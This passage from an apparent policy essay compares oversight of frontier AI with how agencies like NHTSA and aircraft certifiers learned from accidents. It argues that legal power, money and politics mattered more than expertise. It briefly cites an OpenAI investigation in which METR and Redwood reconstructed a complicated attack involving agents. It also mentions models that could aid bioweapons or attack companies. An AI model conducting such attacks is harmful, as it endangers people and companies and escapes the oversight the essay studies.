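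The agencies mostly learned from failures, which may be the most serious difference between their work and oversight of frontier models. NHTSA had years of Autopilot crashes to study, and Congress changed aircraft certification after two accidents. Each failure was terrible for the people involved, but it stayed within one industry and left regulators time to respond. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that attacked many companies at once, might not leave that time. The possibility of wider harm could also bring more money and political attention than a consumer agency gets. In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

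Finally, the evaluators know far more about AI than most of the seven agencies did. But the cases suggest that weak oversight had more to do with legal power, money and politics than with missing expertise, so the evaluators' knowledge is not a strong reason to expect better results. The OpenAI investigation fits that pattern. METR and Redwood understood the agents well enough to reconstruct a complicated attack in a few weeks. More expertise would have helped them read the records but would not have given them the right to ask about OpenAI's safeguards.
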